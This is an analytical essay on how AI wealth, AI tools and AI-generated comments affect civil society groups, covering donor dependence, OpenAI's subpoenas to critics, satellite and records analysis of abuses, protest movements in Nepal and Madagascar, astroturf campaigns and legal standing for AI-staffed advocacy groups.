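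CIVICUS Monitor's *People Power Under Attack 2025* (2025), the latest annual rating of 198 countries and territories, found civil society under severe attack in 122 of them. At least 66 adopted or proposed restrictive laws that year. Only 7 percent of the world's people lived where civic space was open or fairly open, down from more than 14 percent a year earlier, according to Global Issues' *A Grim Year for Democracy and Civic Freedoms* (2025).

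The halving is less dramatic than it sounds, because when a large country slips just below a threshold, all its inhabitants change category. The monitor lowered its ratings of the United States, Germany, France and Italy that year, and those four countries hold almost 7 percent of the world's population. The monitor judged that civic space in those countries had become worse, but their NGOs still had far more freedom than Georgia's.

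### When one donor replaces half the members

A group funded by its own members can ignore both foreign donors and ministers who hand out grants. If 100,000 members each pay $400 a year, the group receives $40 million, and no single member matters much to its budget. An unpopular decision would reduce that budget by a tenth only if 10,000 members quit over it.

Suppose AI takes many of the members' jobs and lowers wages for the rest. Membership halves, as it already has in many unions for other reasons, and the group cuts its dues to $320 to help people stay. Its income falls to $16 million. A donor who has grown rich from AI offers the missing $24 million and asks for nothing in return.

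The group has its old budget back, but 60 percent of it now comes from one donor. If she left, the remaining members would have to pay $800 each to keep that budget, two and a half times what they pay now. She has no collective action problem and may never need to make a threat. Leaders who know what she would dislike can avoid it without being asked, and they may come to believe they chose their priorities themselves.

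The members have less influence over their organization. If a fifth of them withheld their contributions, it would lose $3.2 million, or 8 percent of its budget, compared with $8 million, or 20 percent, in the original group.

In the early 1920s the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) concentrated on lynching and mob violence. After an anti-lynching bill died in the Senate, it needed money and turned to the American Fund for Public Service, known as the Garland Fund after the young heir who had financed it. In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), the political scientist Megan Ming Francis draws on the two organizations' correspondence to argue that the fund used this need to move the NAACP toward education. She calls this "movement capture".

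The fund's white leaders did not oppose civil rights, but they thought another issue mattered more and had the money to make their view prevail. Many people would say the fund chose well, since the school campaign eventually led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools. But Francis argues that Black Americans who feared being murdered had put a different problem first.

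Other readings of the case are possible. James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP, also sat on the fund's board, so the NAACP could have influenced the fund too. The NAACP's lawyers had their own reason to prefer the courts after Congress failed to act. One case also cannot show how often funders redirect movements. But the fund affected what the NAACP did while supplying far less than 60 percent of its income over these years. A donor who supplied that much would have a far stronger position.

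Donors can also shape a movement by choosing which groups to fund. The sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert found in 1986 that foundations had responded to Black protest mostly by funding moderate, professionally staffed organizations. This could shape the movement without any group changing its views, because the groups the foundations liked could grow while the others had to rely on volunteers.

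### The AI industry's money

AI has already created philanthropic fortunes on this scale. After a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. The foundation committed $25 billion to health research and to protecting society against AI's risks. That December it announced $40.5 million in grants to 208 community nonprofits, which could spend the money as they chose. The grants averaged about $195,000.

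A foundation with $130 billion would give away $6.5 billion a year if it spent 5 percent of its wealth annually, about as much as 16 million people paying $400 each in annual dues. Most of this wealth is in OpenAI shares, so the foundation gains when the company does well. A nonprofit that hopes for a second grant therefore has a reason to soften its criticism of OpenAI, even if the first grant came without conditions.

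Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, as Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Employees have also promised to donate shares worth billions of dollars. These pledges could save many lives if the money goes to global health. They could also place the founders of one company among the largest funders of groups that study and criticize AI.

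AI companies and investors also spend on American elections. Leading the Future, a political action committee that can raise unlimited sums, started in August 2025 with backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It raised about $125 million that year. It favors a single set of national rules over a patchwork of state laws. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety bill and was running for Congress.

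In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor stronger safeguards. The donation makes it harder for one side to dominate the debate over regulation, but it does less for people whose concerns neither side shares. Two AI companies can disagree about safety testing and still both benefit from low taxes on AI profits. A union that still had the money to campaign would be more likely to raise that subject.

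### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

Companies can also burden groups they do not fund. In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing OpenAI, the company subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. A sheriff's deputy delivered one subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group with three full-time employees. Calvin said the subpoena demanded his private messages about a California AI safety bill that Encode supported.

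OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the case. He said that several groups had begun to oppose OpenAI's restructuring after Musk did, and that the company wanted to know who was paying them and whether they were coordinating with Musk. He called the subpoenas a normal part of litigation. Calvin said Musk had not funded Encode's work on the issue. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great.

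A company sued by a rich competitor may fairly ask whether that competitor is secretly funding its other opponents. That reason better justifies a subpoena to Encode, which had joined the case, than to groups that had not, and it hardly explains a demand for messages about a state bill. Answering a subpoena is also much harder for a small group. If lawyers charge $30,000, a nonprofit with a $300,000 annual budget loses a tenth of it, while the same expense would be negligible for OpenAI. Tyler Johnston, who ran the Midas Project, another group OpenAI targeted, later said insurers had refused to cover his group because of the dispute.

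### Rich donors who fund watchdogs

Large donors have often paid for groups that challenge the powerful. The Garland Fund supported unions and the ACLU, and the Ford Foundation helped start several of the legal organizations that sued American governments over civil rights and pollution. A rich donor may take risks that thousands of frightened members would not, and can fund a cause too unpopular to attract many members. If AI creates a hundred new billionaires who disagree with one another, a group that offends one might get funding from another.

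This reply is right about work such as investigations and lawsuits, which need expert staff more than a large membership and which one generous donor can pay for. It is less certain that the donors would be independent of one another. A hundred people who all own shares in AI companies could lose interest in the same criticism at once, like aid donors following a political trend. They may also need government contracts, permits for data centers or approval for mergers, so a ruler could press them to stop funding a group that annoyed him.

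An endowment would make a donor's later opinions matter less. If a group can safely spend 4 percent of its investments a year, it needs $600 million to replace the donor's $24 million annual gift. Once she has given that money without conditions, she cannot take it back. But the group's leaders would no longer need her or most of their members, and might stop listening to them. A government could also tax or freeze the investments, as Georgia did with money groups already had in the bank. Keeping the endowment abroad would protect it from seizure, but each payment to the group would count as foreign funding.

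Public matching funds would make members more important instead. If the government added $1.50 to every dollar of dues, the 50,000 members paying $320 would bring in the whole $40 million. Each member who quit would cost the group $800, so its leaders would have more reason to keep members satisfied than they had before AI. New York City already matches small donations to candidates at up to eight to one.

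Matching donations still favors people who can afford to give. Hungary and Italy let taxpayers direct a small share of their income tax to a nonprofit they choose, at no cost to themselves, but people who lost their wages would have little tax to direct. A voucher of equal value for every adult would avoid both problems. Seattle has given residents $100 in vouchers for local candidates at each election since 2017, and a similar program could cover unions and advocacy groups.

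All these programs depend on the government continuing to pay groups that criticize it. Georgia and Botswana withdrew their grants within a short time. Vouchers would be somewhat harder to abolish, because every voter would notice the loss. They would also have to reach groups the government disliked, so the law should let citizens choose the recipients and put a body that ministers cannot dismiss in charge of administration.

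## What AI adds to civil society's power to monitor and resist

A group that has lost donors or members could still protect rights if AI let it work with less money and fewer people. To enforce a right, people have to detect a violation, prove it, publicize it and punish the violator. AI already helps groups with the first three, although independent evaluations are scarce. There is much less evidence that it helps anyone punish a violator.

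### Detecting violations

Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) have been at war since April 2023, often in places that reporters cannot reach. *Near-Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Atwal, Pfoser and Rothbart, 2025) adapts a model to find burned areas in commercial satellite images. The model converts each square of land, about 100 meters across, into a short numerical summary, then compares summaries from before and after an attack and flags large changes. It does not require people to label thousands of pictures of burned houses first.

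The researchers tested the model on five attacks from 2024. It missed fewer burned areas than three older methods, and they estimate that it could detect fires within about 24 to 30 hours in clear weather. But analysts had already verified all five attacks, so the test does not measure how many false alarms the model would raise across the whole country. Sudan contains roughly 200 million squares of that size. If the model wrongly flagged one in 10,000, each full scan would give analysts 20,000 false alarms to check. The model also cannot identify who started a fire. Atwal and colleagues acknowledge that people still do much of the work of assessing war damage from satellite images.

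After the RSF captured the Sudanese city of El Fasher on 26 October 2025, Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab used satellite images to identify at least 150 clusters of objects "consistent with human remains", according to JURIST's *Yale researchers document evidence of mass killings in Sudan's El-Fasher* (2025). By 28 November, 108 of the clusters had changed in size and 57 of those were no longer visible, which suggests that someone had removed bodies. Middle East Eye reports that the lab could not say with high confidence that all the disturbed earth it saw was mass graves. In JusticeInfo's *In Sudan, satellite images uncover atrocities in El-Fasher*, the lab's Nathaniel Raymond calls aerial images the only way to monitor the city.

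Software can also search public spending records. In 2016 Brazilian volunteers built a program called Rosie to look for suspicious expense claims by members of congress, and it found one member who had claimed 13 meals in a day. Rosie could not tell fraud from a clerical error, so people had to check its findings, and only the authorities could punish anyone.

### Proving them

A 2018 California law requires police forces to release records of misconduct and serious uses of force. A coalition of 18 organizations now requests these records from nearly 700 agencies every year. In August 2025, the coalition opened a searchable database with millions of pages on tens of thousands of cases. *How LLMs Made the Police Records Access Project Possible*, by HRDAG, a nonprofit that analyzes human rights data, explains that the documents arrived without useful labels. Language models extracted dates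 and other facts, which the team used to group documents about the same incident. The models also helped remove home addresses and medical details.

HRDAG says people supervised this work continuously, but its account gives no error rate. Even if the models overlooked private information on only one page in 10,000, a collection of 2 million pages would expose it on 200 of them.

Errors also matter when researchers match lists of victims. Suppose a church lists 600 people killed in a war, a human rights group lists 500, and 300 names are on both lists. If the lists are independent and every victim was equally likely to appear, researchers can estimate the total by multiplying the lengths of the lists and dividing by the overlap:

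600 × 500 / 300 = 1,000

The lists contain 800 different people, so an estimated total of 1,000 victims means about 200 appear on neither. But if software misses 50 of the matches because names are spelled differently, the estimated total rises to 1,200. A government accused of the killings could use such a mistake to discredit the whole count.

Independent evaluations support keeping people involved. START, a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland, tested language models on its database of more than 200,000 attacks and found that AI made the work more efficient but that full automation would not be accurate enough. Models have more trouble with legal judgment. In *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, a pilot test checked by human rights lawyers and other professionals, leading models scored between 34 and 58 percent, depending on the type of reasoning. A group can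 therefore trust AI more to find an officer's name in a file than to decide whether the officer violated someone's rights.

### Forged evidence and true evidence called fake

AI also makes abuses harder to prove by making evidence easy to forge. Suppose a group receives 1,000 videos of a crackdown and needs two hours to verify each one. If the government's supporters send in 9,000 fakes, the work grows from 2,000 hours to 20,000. If the group publishes even one fake, officials can cite it to dismiss everything else.

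Officials can also claim that genuine evidence is fake. In 2023 an opposition politician in India released two recordings in which a state finance minister seemed to accuse members of his own party of corruption. The minister said both recordings were fabricated. Experts consulted by the news site Rest of World thought that one might have been altered but that the other was authentic.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing a scandal as misinformation. In survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, politicians gained support this way when people had read about the scandal, but not when people had seen it on video. The researchers ran these experiments before convincing AI video was widely available, so video may offer less protection now.

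Groups can make evidence harder to forge or deny. The eyeWitness to Atrocities app records when and where a user takes a picture and stores a copy that nobody can secretly edit. In 2018 a military court in the Democratic Republic of the Congo convicted two militia leaders in a case where the evidence included photographs taken with the app. The app is little use for old footage or for a witness using an ordinary camera. Satellite images from another company can help in those cases, because a forger would have to fake both the footage and the satellite images so that they matched.

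### Telling people and helping them agree

Machine translation lets local groups reach foreign courts and journalists. In 2022 Meta released a free model that translates among 200 languages, including many that commercial services had neglected. Relying on machine translation for testimony is still risky. In one American asylum case, a translation tool reportedly changed "I" to "we" in a Pashto speaker's statement, and the court rejected her claim because the statement no longer matched her interviews.

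Hearing about a violation may not change anyone's mind, as the Turkish and American survey experiments found. People also have to agree on what to demand. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to help small groups find common ground. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Each participant writes an opinion. One language model drafts possible group statements, for example 32 of them, and a second predicts how each participant would rank them. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and presents the winning statement. Participants criticize the statement, and the system revises it.

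In the main experiments, participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterward. The advantage in quality was modest, but the AI took seconds to write a statement rather than minutes. Most of the evidence comes from the company that built the system. The system's output depends on how it counts votes, and Tessler and colleagues note that its designers could give minorities more weight. Whoever runs such a system for a movement could therefore influence what the movement appears to want.

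Polis, software that Taiwan has used since 2015, lets participants submit short statements and vote on one another's. It groups people who vote alike and shows where the groups agree, but it does not write a joint statement. Taiwan used it to discuss how to regulate Uber, and the government adopted rules that reflected much of the agreement. The government had become interested in such tools after students occupied parliament for more than three weeks in 2014, so protest may have helped persuade officials to listen.

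*Habermolt* (2026) points out that people still have to read, write and come back, which limits how many will take part however fast the software is. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites critics who object to treating consensus as the goal and fear that technical fixes will take the politics out of public decisions. The second objection matters for groups defending a right, because tenants may have little common ground with a mayor who has banned their march and may need to defeat him.

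### Why large crowds win less often

In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues that easy mobilization can leave a movement weak. The organizers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months arranging buses, food and a sound system. Through this tedious work, they learned to make decisions together and showed the government that they could do more than gather a crowd. A movement that gathers a similar crowd in days through social media has not had that practice. When Turkey's government offered to talk during the Gezi Park protests of 2013, the protesters had no accepted way to choose representatives or approve a deal.

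AI could make this problem worse by taking over more of the tedious work. It could also prepare a movement for talks by summarizing members' views and comparing offers. But a negotiator must be able to promise that protests will stop if the government gives way, and software cannot give her that authority.

Nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government or win independence have succeeded less often as digital organizing has spread. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) reports that their success rate stayed above 40 percent from the 1960s until about 2010 and reached 65 percent in the 1990s. From 2010 to 2019 it was below 34 percent, even though 96 such campaigns began in that decade, more than in any other since 1900.

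Chenoweth considers whether governments have become more skilled at repression, but puts more weight on changes in the movements. Average peak participation fell from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent after 2010. Movements also relied more on demonstrations than on strikes, and more than half had a violent fringe, up from about a third. Digital organizing helped them gather crowds quickly, but it did not help them build organizations that could plan and negotiate, and it made them easier to watch.

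Some of the decline may reflect better records. Chenoweth notes that new technology makes it easier to learn about events that once went unreported. Suppose a past decade had 60 campaigns, of which 20 succeeded, but 20 small failures went unrecorded. Historians would calculate a success rate of 50 percent, when the true rate was 33 percent. If phones now record every failure, the measured success rate and the average size of recorded campaigns will both fall, even if nothing else changes.

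Violent campaigns have also become less successful, with only 8 percent succeeding after 2010. Their decline began long before social media, so digital organizing cannot be the whole explanation. Stronger governments probably contributed to both trends. *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion* (Cebul, 2025) argues that digital technology at first helped civil society because autocrats were unprepared, but that they later learned to use it for censorship and surveillance. If autocrats can stop mass protests from forming, soldiers never face the crowds that might persuade them to defect.

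*Nonviolent Action Lab*, a page from Chenoweth's research group at Harvard's Ash Center, gives a bleaker figure, reporting that mass movements demanding democracy have lost in about 90 percent of cases since 2010. It does not define those cases, so Chenoweth's article is the better guide to the size of the decline.

### Nepal and Madagascar after the protests

Youth movements that organized online brought down two governments in 2025. Nepal's protests grew out of anger at corruption and economic hardship, and began on 8 September after the government briefly banned major social media platforms. Security forces shot protesters, and crowds burned parliament and other public buildings. The violence killed 76 people in two days, and Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli resigned.

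The movement had no elected leaders, so thousands of people used Discord, a chat platform, to debate what to do next. Many backed Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, who became interim prime minister after talks involving the president, the army and young activists. The Rastriya Swatantra Party, founded in 2022, won the election she held in March 2026, and Balendra Shah, a former rapper, became prime minister.

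A year later, people disagreed about what the protests had achieved. In The Straits Times' *Nepalis mark a year since deadly protests that toppled government* (2026), one former protester says the political change was worth it, while another complains that the culprits are free. An inquiry had recommended further investigation of several officials, including Oli. The New Indian Express' *Nepal marks first anniversary of Gen Z movement* quotes an activist who says the government has not fully met any of the movement's demands. The Kathmandu Post's *Gen Z uprising reshaped Nepal's politics* (2026) reports that injured protesters and bereaved families say they never received promised medical care and jobs. The new government has also had to handle floods that killed more than 1,300 people in Nepal in August.

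In Madagascar, protests over water and power cuts began on 25 September 2025. *Madagascar's Gen Z revolution banished authoritarian rule* (Rakotoarison, 2026) describes how witnesses posted evidence of arrests and beatings, which brought the movement new support. The protesters had detected, proved and publicized the violations. Lawyers organized to defend detainees, and others raised money and set up safe houses. President Andry Rajoelina fled after Capsat, an elite army unit, joined the protesters. Its commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, took power on 17 October.

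The soldiers' defection removed the president without giving the protesters control of what followed. Daily Maverick's *From Gen Z revolt to junta control* (2026), an opinion article, says the new rulers made almost 600 appointments without consulting the youth movement. When activists called a march in April 2026 over the slow pace of reform, the authorities jailed six of them. One spent 13 days in custody, accused of endangering state security, according to Africanews' *Madagascar's Gen Z protesters mark one year since Rajoelina's fall* (2026).

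The movement was poorly placed to respond. Someone hacked and deleted its main Facebook page, which had about 200,000 followers, shortly before the army changed sides. The activists later split into factions, one of which supports the colonel. allAfrica's *Au moins 20 détenus politiques après un an de Refondation* (2026) reports that Amnesty International counted at least 20 political detainees after the colonel's first year. The army has promised a draft constitution by May 2027, followed by a referendum, according to allAfrica's *A Year After Madagascar's Gen Z Protests, Little Has Changed* (2026). It set that timetable after a bloc of neighboring countries called for a return to constitutional rule.

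The movements in Nepal and Madagascar were both good at gathering crowds online, but Nepal got an election within six months and Madagascar got a military ruler. Nepal's army let a civilian take over, and an existing party there could turn public anger into seats. Those advantages mattered more than online organizing, and better software would not have given Madagascar's activists either one.

### What governments have that groups do not

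Governments hold tax, phone and police records that no private group can match. They can also buy more computing power and order companies to hand over data. In an essay summarized in Journal of Democracy's *Safeguarding Democracy for the AI Era*, Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts argue that autocracies have a further advantage because they collect valuable data from democracies, while democracies absorb data that repression has distorted.

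Falling AI prices narrow part of this gap. Suppose a group has a million pages of police records, and a person paid $20 an hour needs two minutes to read each page. Reading them all would cost about $667,000. If a model can process 1,000 pages for $1, the whole collection costs $1,000, plus about $33,000 for people to check one page in 20. A small nonprofit might be able to raise that. But if the model's price fell by another nine-tenths, the group would save only $900, because nearly all the remaining expense is human checking. A cheaper model also wouldn't give the group access to records that the police refused to release, so after a certain point, a law that opens more files would help it more than a further drop in price.

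Groups that rely on a few suppliers can suddenly lose access. In March 2025 the US government suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images through an American program. That May, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. A small human rights group would be even less able to resist such pressure.

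Open models, which anyone can download, offer some protection because no company can switch off a copy that a group runs itself or read the testimony it processes. HRDAG's *Improving LLM-driven info extraction* (2024) describes testing open and commercial models on finding police officers' names in wrongful conviction files. Open models have not usually matched the best commercial ones, but a group sorting documents may not need the best. Open models cannot replace a satellite company's images, and governments can download them too.

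### When AI would help challengers more

AI is most likely to favor challengers where the evidence is outside the government's control and someone independent of the government can act on it. California's police database meets both conditions, because the law forces agencies to release records and defense lawyers can use them in court. In El Fasher, satellites provided the evidence, but no court or army could stop the RSF. A government that controls both the records and the courts would probably gain more from AI than its critics would.

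Challengers also need an organization that can agree on demands and keep up the pressure. After Bernardo Arévalo won Guatemala's presidential election in 2023, prosecutors tried to overturn the result. Cebul credits an Indigenous movement with stopping them. Communities with long-established leaders blocked roads across the country and camped outside the attorney general's office for months. American sanctions on officials also helped, and Arévalo took office in January 2024.

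AI could help such communities document abuses and coordinate supplies. Automation might also weaken their road blockades less than it would weaken a strike, because a crowd can stop a driverless truck as easily as one with a driver. But the blockades would still fail if the police, or the machines that replaced them, cleared the road by force.

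## Whether advocacy groups staffed by AI could exert pressure without members

Guatemala's Indigenous movement could block roads because thousands of people turned up. Many advocacy groups never ask supporters to turn up. They have donors, an office and professional staff, and AI agents can already do some of the staff's work. If agents could do nearly all of it, a founder with a modest budget could monitor officials, publish reports and prepare lawsuits without any active members.

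### Groups with donors and staff

*Diminished Democracy* (2003), by the sociologist Theda Skocpol, describes how professionally run groups multiplied in the United States while fewer Americans joined groups that met regularly. Her article "Associations without Members," in *The American Prospect*, reports that a standard directory listed about 6,500 national associations in 1958 and almost 23,000 in 1990. The civil rights lawyer Marian Wright Edelman founded the Children's Defense Fund with foundation money and a staff of experts. AARP, which lobbies for older Americans, had more than 33 million members, but only 5 to 10 percent took part in its chapters.

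Skocpol explains that managers may like members who join by mail because these members don't choose leaders or debate policy. Two researchers she quotes say such members "contribute without 'meddling'". A group staffed by AI might cost so little to run that it would not need their money.

Walker, McCarthy and Baumgartner dispute part of this history. They found that groups with staff but no members had not grown as a proportion of advocacy groups since the 1960s, and had not displaced membership groups among peace, women's and human rights organizations. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a group like AARP has members even if most of them never meet. But Walker and his colleagues also found that membership groups provide a base for professional advocacy. If so, AI-staffed groups may do best where membership groups are already strong and worst where they are weak, which is where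 people most need a substitute.

The older federations also had serious faults, since most excluded people by race and separated men from women. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Democracy Deficit* summarizes Skocpol's view that professional groups brought expertise and gave women and minorities more of a voice, but left masses of Americans less well represented.

In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), the political scientist Hahrie Han compared more and less active local chapters of national health and environmental associations to see what active members add. The less active chapters mostly either relied on a few people to do the work or asked many people for small favors. The most active ones also taught volunteers to recruit and lead others. A volunteer who has organized one meeting can organize the next if the paid organizer quits or goes to prison, but a group staffed only by AI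 would have no such volunteers.

### What each kind of pressure needs

Research and lawsuits mainly need skill and money, whereas votes, strikes, boycotts and crowds need people. The table shows how much AI agents can supply of each in 2026.

| Form of pressure | What gives it force | What AI agents can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Skill and access to records | Much of the searching and drafting, with people checking the results |
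| Lawsuits | A harmed plaintiff, a lawyer and a court the government obeys | Legal research and drafts |
| Letters and comments | Evidence that real people care | Unlimited text |
| Votes | Registered voters | Reminders and arguments |
| Strikes | Workers an employer needs | Planning |
| Boycotts | Customers' money | Advice on what to avoid |
| Crowds | People willing to turn up | Logistics |

An AI-staffed group without members could try to recruit people, and it might do so well, since AI has outperformed professional canvassers at raising money in experiments. But if those recruits then voted or marched together, the pressure would come from them, and they would effectively be its members.

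### Why free letters lose force

A letter influences a legislator mostly because writing it takes effort, which suggests that the author cares. AI can produce letters without anyone's help, but those letters would probably have less influence.

Suppose 5 percent of a legislator's 10,000 constituents care strongly about a bill. If 10 percent of those 500 people write to her, she receives 50 letters. If 0.1 percent of the other 9,500 write, she receives another 9 or 10. Each letter therefore has an 84 percent chance of coming from someone who cares strongly about the bill.

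Now suppose AI can write and send a letter in seconds, so half of the people who care and a quarter of the rest write to her. She receives 250 letters from the first group and 2,375 from the second, and the chance that a letter's author cares falls to about 10 percent. People who care are now only twice as likely to write as people who don't, down from 100 times as likely.

Counting the letters would not help her much either. Before AI, if the share of constituents who cared had doubled to 10 percent, the number of letters would have risen from about 60 to 109. With AI, the same change would raise it from 2,625 to 2,750, an increase of only 5 percent.

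Letters that only add to a total lose most of their force, but a letter can still be useful for what it contains. A tenant who describes a broken boiler in her building gives the legislator a fact to check, whether or not AI corrected her grammar. AI may also help people who write poorly or in a second language explain a real grievance.

### An experiment with state legislators

The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators could recognize letters written by AI. As they explain in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, in 2020 they asked students to write left-leaning and right-leaning letters on six issues. They used these letters to train GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to write similar ones. They then sent 32,398 emails, some by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators and compared how often each kind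 got a reply.

Overall, the reply rates differed by only 2 percentage points. They were nearly identical on gun control and health policy. The AI letters got slightly more replies on education, though the difference could be due to chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, their reply rate was only about 4 points lower.

A reply is a limited measure of influence, because an aide can send one without telling the legislator about the letter. The experiment shows that offices mostly treated the AI letters as genuine, but not that the letters changed a vote. Some of the letters contained obvious mistakes, such as one from a "Rebecca Johnson" who called herself a single father. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, so the experiment probably understates how convincing AI letters can be now.

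Kreps and Kriner mention software that detects AI-written text with almost 90 percent accuracy. If it wrongly flagged a tenth of human-written letters, an office that discarded every flagged letter would ignore 100 of every 1,000 people who had written their own. The software also could not distinguish a forged letter from one that a real constituent had asked AI to draft. Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators rely more on opinion polls and town meetings.

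### Fake comments before and after AI

Forgers have flooded a government agency with comments without using language models. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. The journalist Tali Arbel (2021) reports in *New York Attorney General* that the state's investigators found nearly 18 million of the comments to be fake. A broadband industry group spent $4.2 million on a campaign for repeal that generated more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, at about 50 cents each. A 19-year-old student who opposed repeal submitted more than 7.7 million.

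The industry group had hired marketing companies to recruit supporters with gift cards and prize draws. Almost all of these companies made up the responses instead, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. Three of the marketing companies agreed to pay more than $4.4 million.

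The fakes were easy to spot because so many were copies. According to Kreps and Kriner, only 6 percent of the comments were unique, and seven texts accounted for 38 percent. Farrell and Schneier wrote in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* that investigators had caught this attack because it was crude, and warned that AI could produce comments that seemed genuine.

*Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, a law review article, calls the alarm over fake comments overwrought and says it rests on a misunderstanding of how agencies make rules. An agency should weigh the reasons people give, so a million copies of a bad argument should count for no more than one. That is a good answer in principle, but the broadband campaign wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover", according to its own documents, so its organizers evidently thought numbers mattered.

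The volume of public comments may have influenced Southern California's air regulator in June 2025, when it was considering smog-reduction fees starting at $100 for new gas furnaces and $50 for new gas water heaters. The regulator estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. Its agenda items usually attract fewer than ten comments, but this proposal drew more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026).

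The regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed authors. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the letters. CiviClick's chief executive suggested that those three had forgotten. He also said that AI had not written the letters in this campaign, although the company uses it in others. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 letters were forged, and people who had never heard of the campaign may have been more likely to reply.

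The board rejected the rules 7 to 5. Wilkins's *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* recounts that insiders told the newspaper the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision, and that the consultant behind the campaign said they made "the ultimate difference". The consultant had an interest in saying so. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* lists other possible causes, including a federal prosecutor's threat to sue over the rules. Almost 40 local governments also opposed them.

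Similar complaints have come from the San Francisco Bay Area, where an air regulator received emails in the names of at least 10 people who had not consented to them. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) describes both cases, but the organization supported the Southern California rules, so it is not neutral.

If officials stop trusting written comments, they will probably pay more attention to people they can count. Sanchez (2026), in *What the data center votes mean for public engagement*, calls the ballot probably the most verified form of public comment, since each voter registers and votes once. In November 2026, American voters chose to limit data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, most of which residents had started by collecting signatures. Public meetings also let officials see who cares, but Sanchez cites a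 study of 115 California cities in which speakers at hearings were older, whiter and more likely to own their homes than their neighbors. Letters that take little effort to produce could therefore make membership groups more valuable, while leaving people who can't attend meetings worse off.

### Who can sue

Lawsuits look more promising for an AI-staffed group, because a good argument is just as strong when it takes little effort to write. But US federal courts will hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Associations usually meet this requirement by showing that one of their members was harmed.

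The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977), in which a commission representing Washington's apple growers sued over North Carolina's ban on closed containers that displayed Washington State's own apple grades. The commission was a state agency with no voluntary members, but the Court let it sue because growers and dealers elected its commissioners and paid for its work, much as members would.

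In a later case brought by a union, the U.S. Supreme Court restated the three conditions from *Hunt*. The association's members must have standing to sue in their own right, the case must concern interests related to the association's purpose, and neither the claim nor the remedy may require individual members to take part. A group made up of AI agents and a donor fails the first condition.

A group without members cannot gain standing to sue by pointing to its own expenses. In *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, medical associations challenged federal rules on the abortion drug mifepristone, partly on the ground that they had spent money studying and opposing the rules. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them. Duane Morris' *Supreme Court Puts an End to "Resource Drain" Standing* quotes the Court's statement that an organization that has not suffered a concrete injury "cannot spend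 its way into standing". By the same logic, a group that spent $1 million on computing to expose an illegal surveillance program could not sue over that expense.

The associations also suggested that if they could not sue, perhaps nobody could. The U.S. Supreme Court (2024) replied that this "is not a reason to find standing". Some violations may therefore have no plaintiff, however much evidence AI collects.

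An AI-staffed group without members could find a harmed person and represent her as a client, as many public-interest law firms do. It could also invite her to join as a member. In 2023 the Supreme Court said that when a group identifies real members and represents them in good faith, courts need not look further into how it operates. A handful of members might be enough for a lawsuit, but a strike would need far more. The group would also need a licensed lawyer, because organizations cannot represent themselves in federal court.

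Courts may narrow associational standing, the doctrine that lets a group sue on behalf of its members. *Access to Mifepristone Still Standing for Now, but Questions Remain* (Amunson, Pillay et al., 2024) notes that Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately in the mifepristone case to address it. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the case put the doctrine itself in danger. Without it, unions and churches would also need individuals willing to sue in their own names, which can be risky when the defendant is the government.

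Other countries have looser rules on who can sue. Since the early 1980s, India's Supreme Court has let people acting in good faith sue on behalf of those too poor or powerless to do so themselves, including bonded laborers. An AI-staffed group with a human director could do much more there, provided the government obeyed the judgments.

### Companies run by AI

An AI system has no legal personality, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting it. For now, an AI-staffed group would have to be an ordinary nonprofit whose human directors are legally responsible for it.

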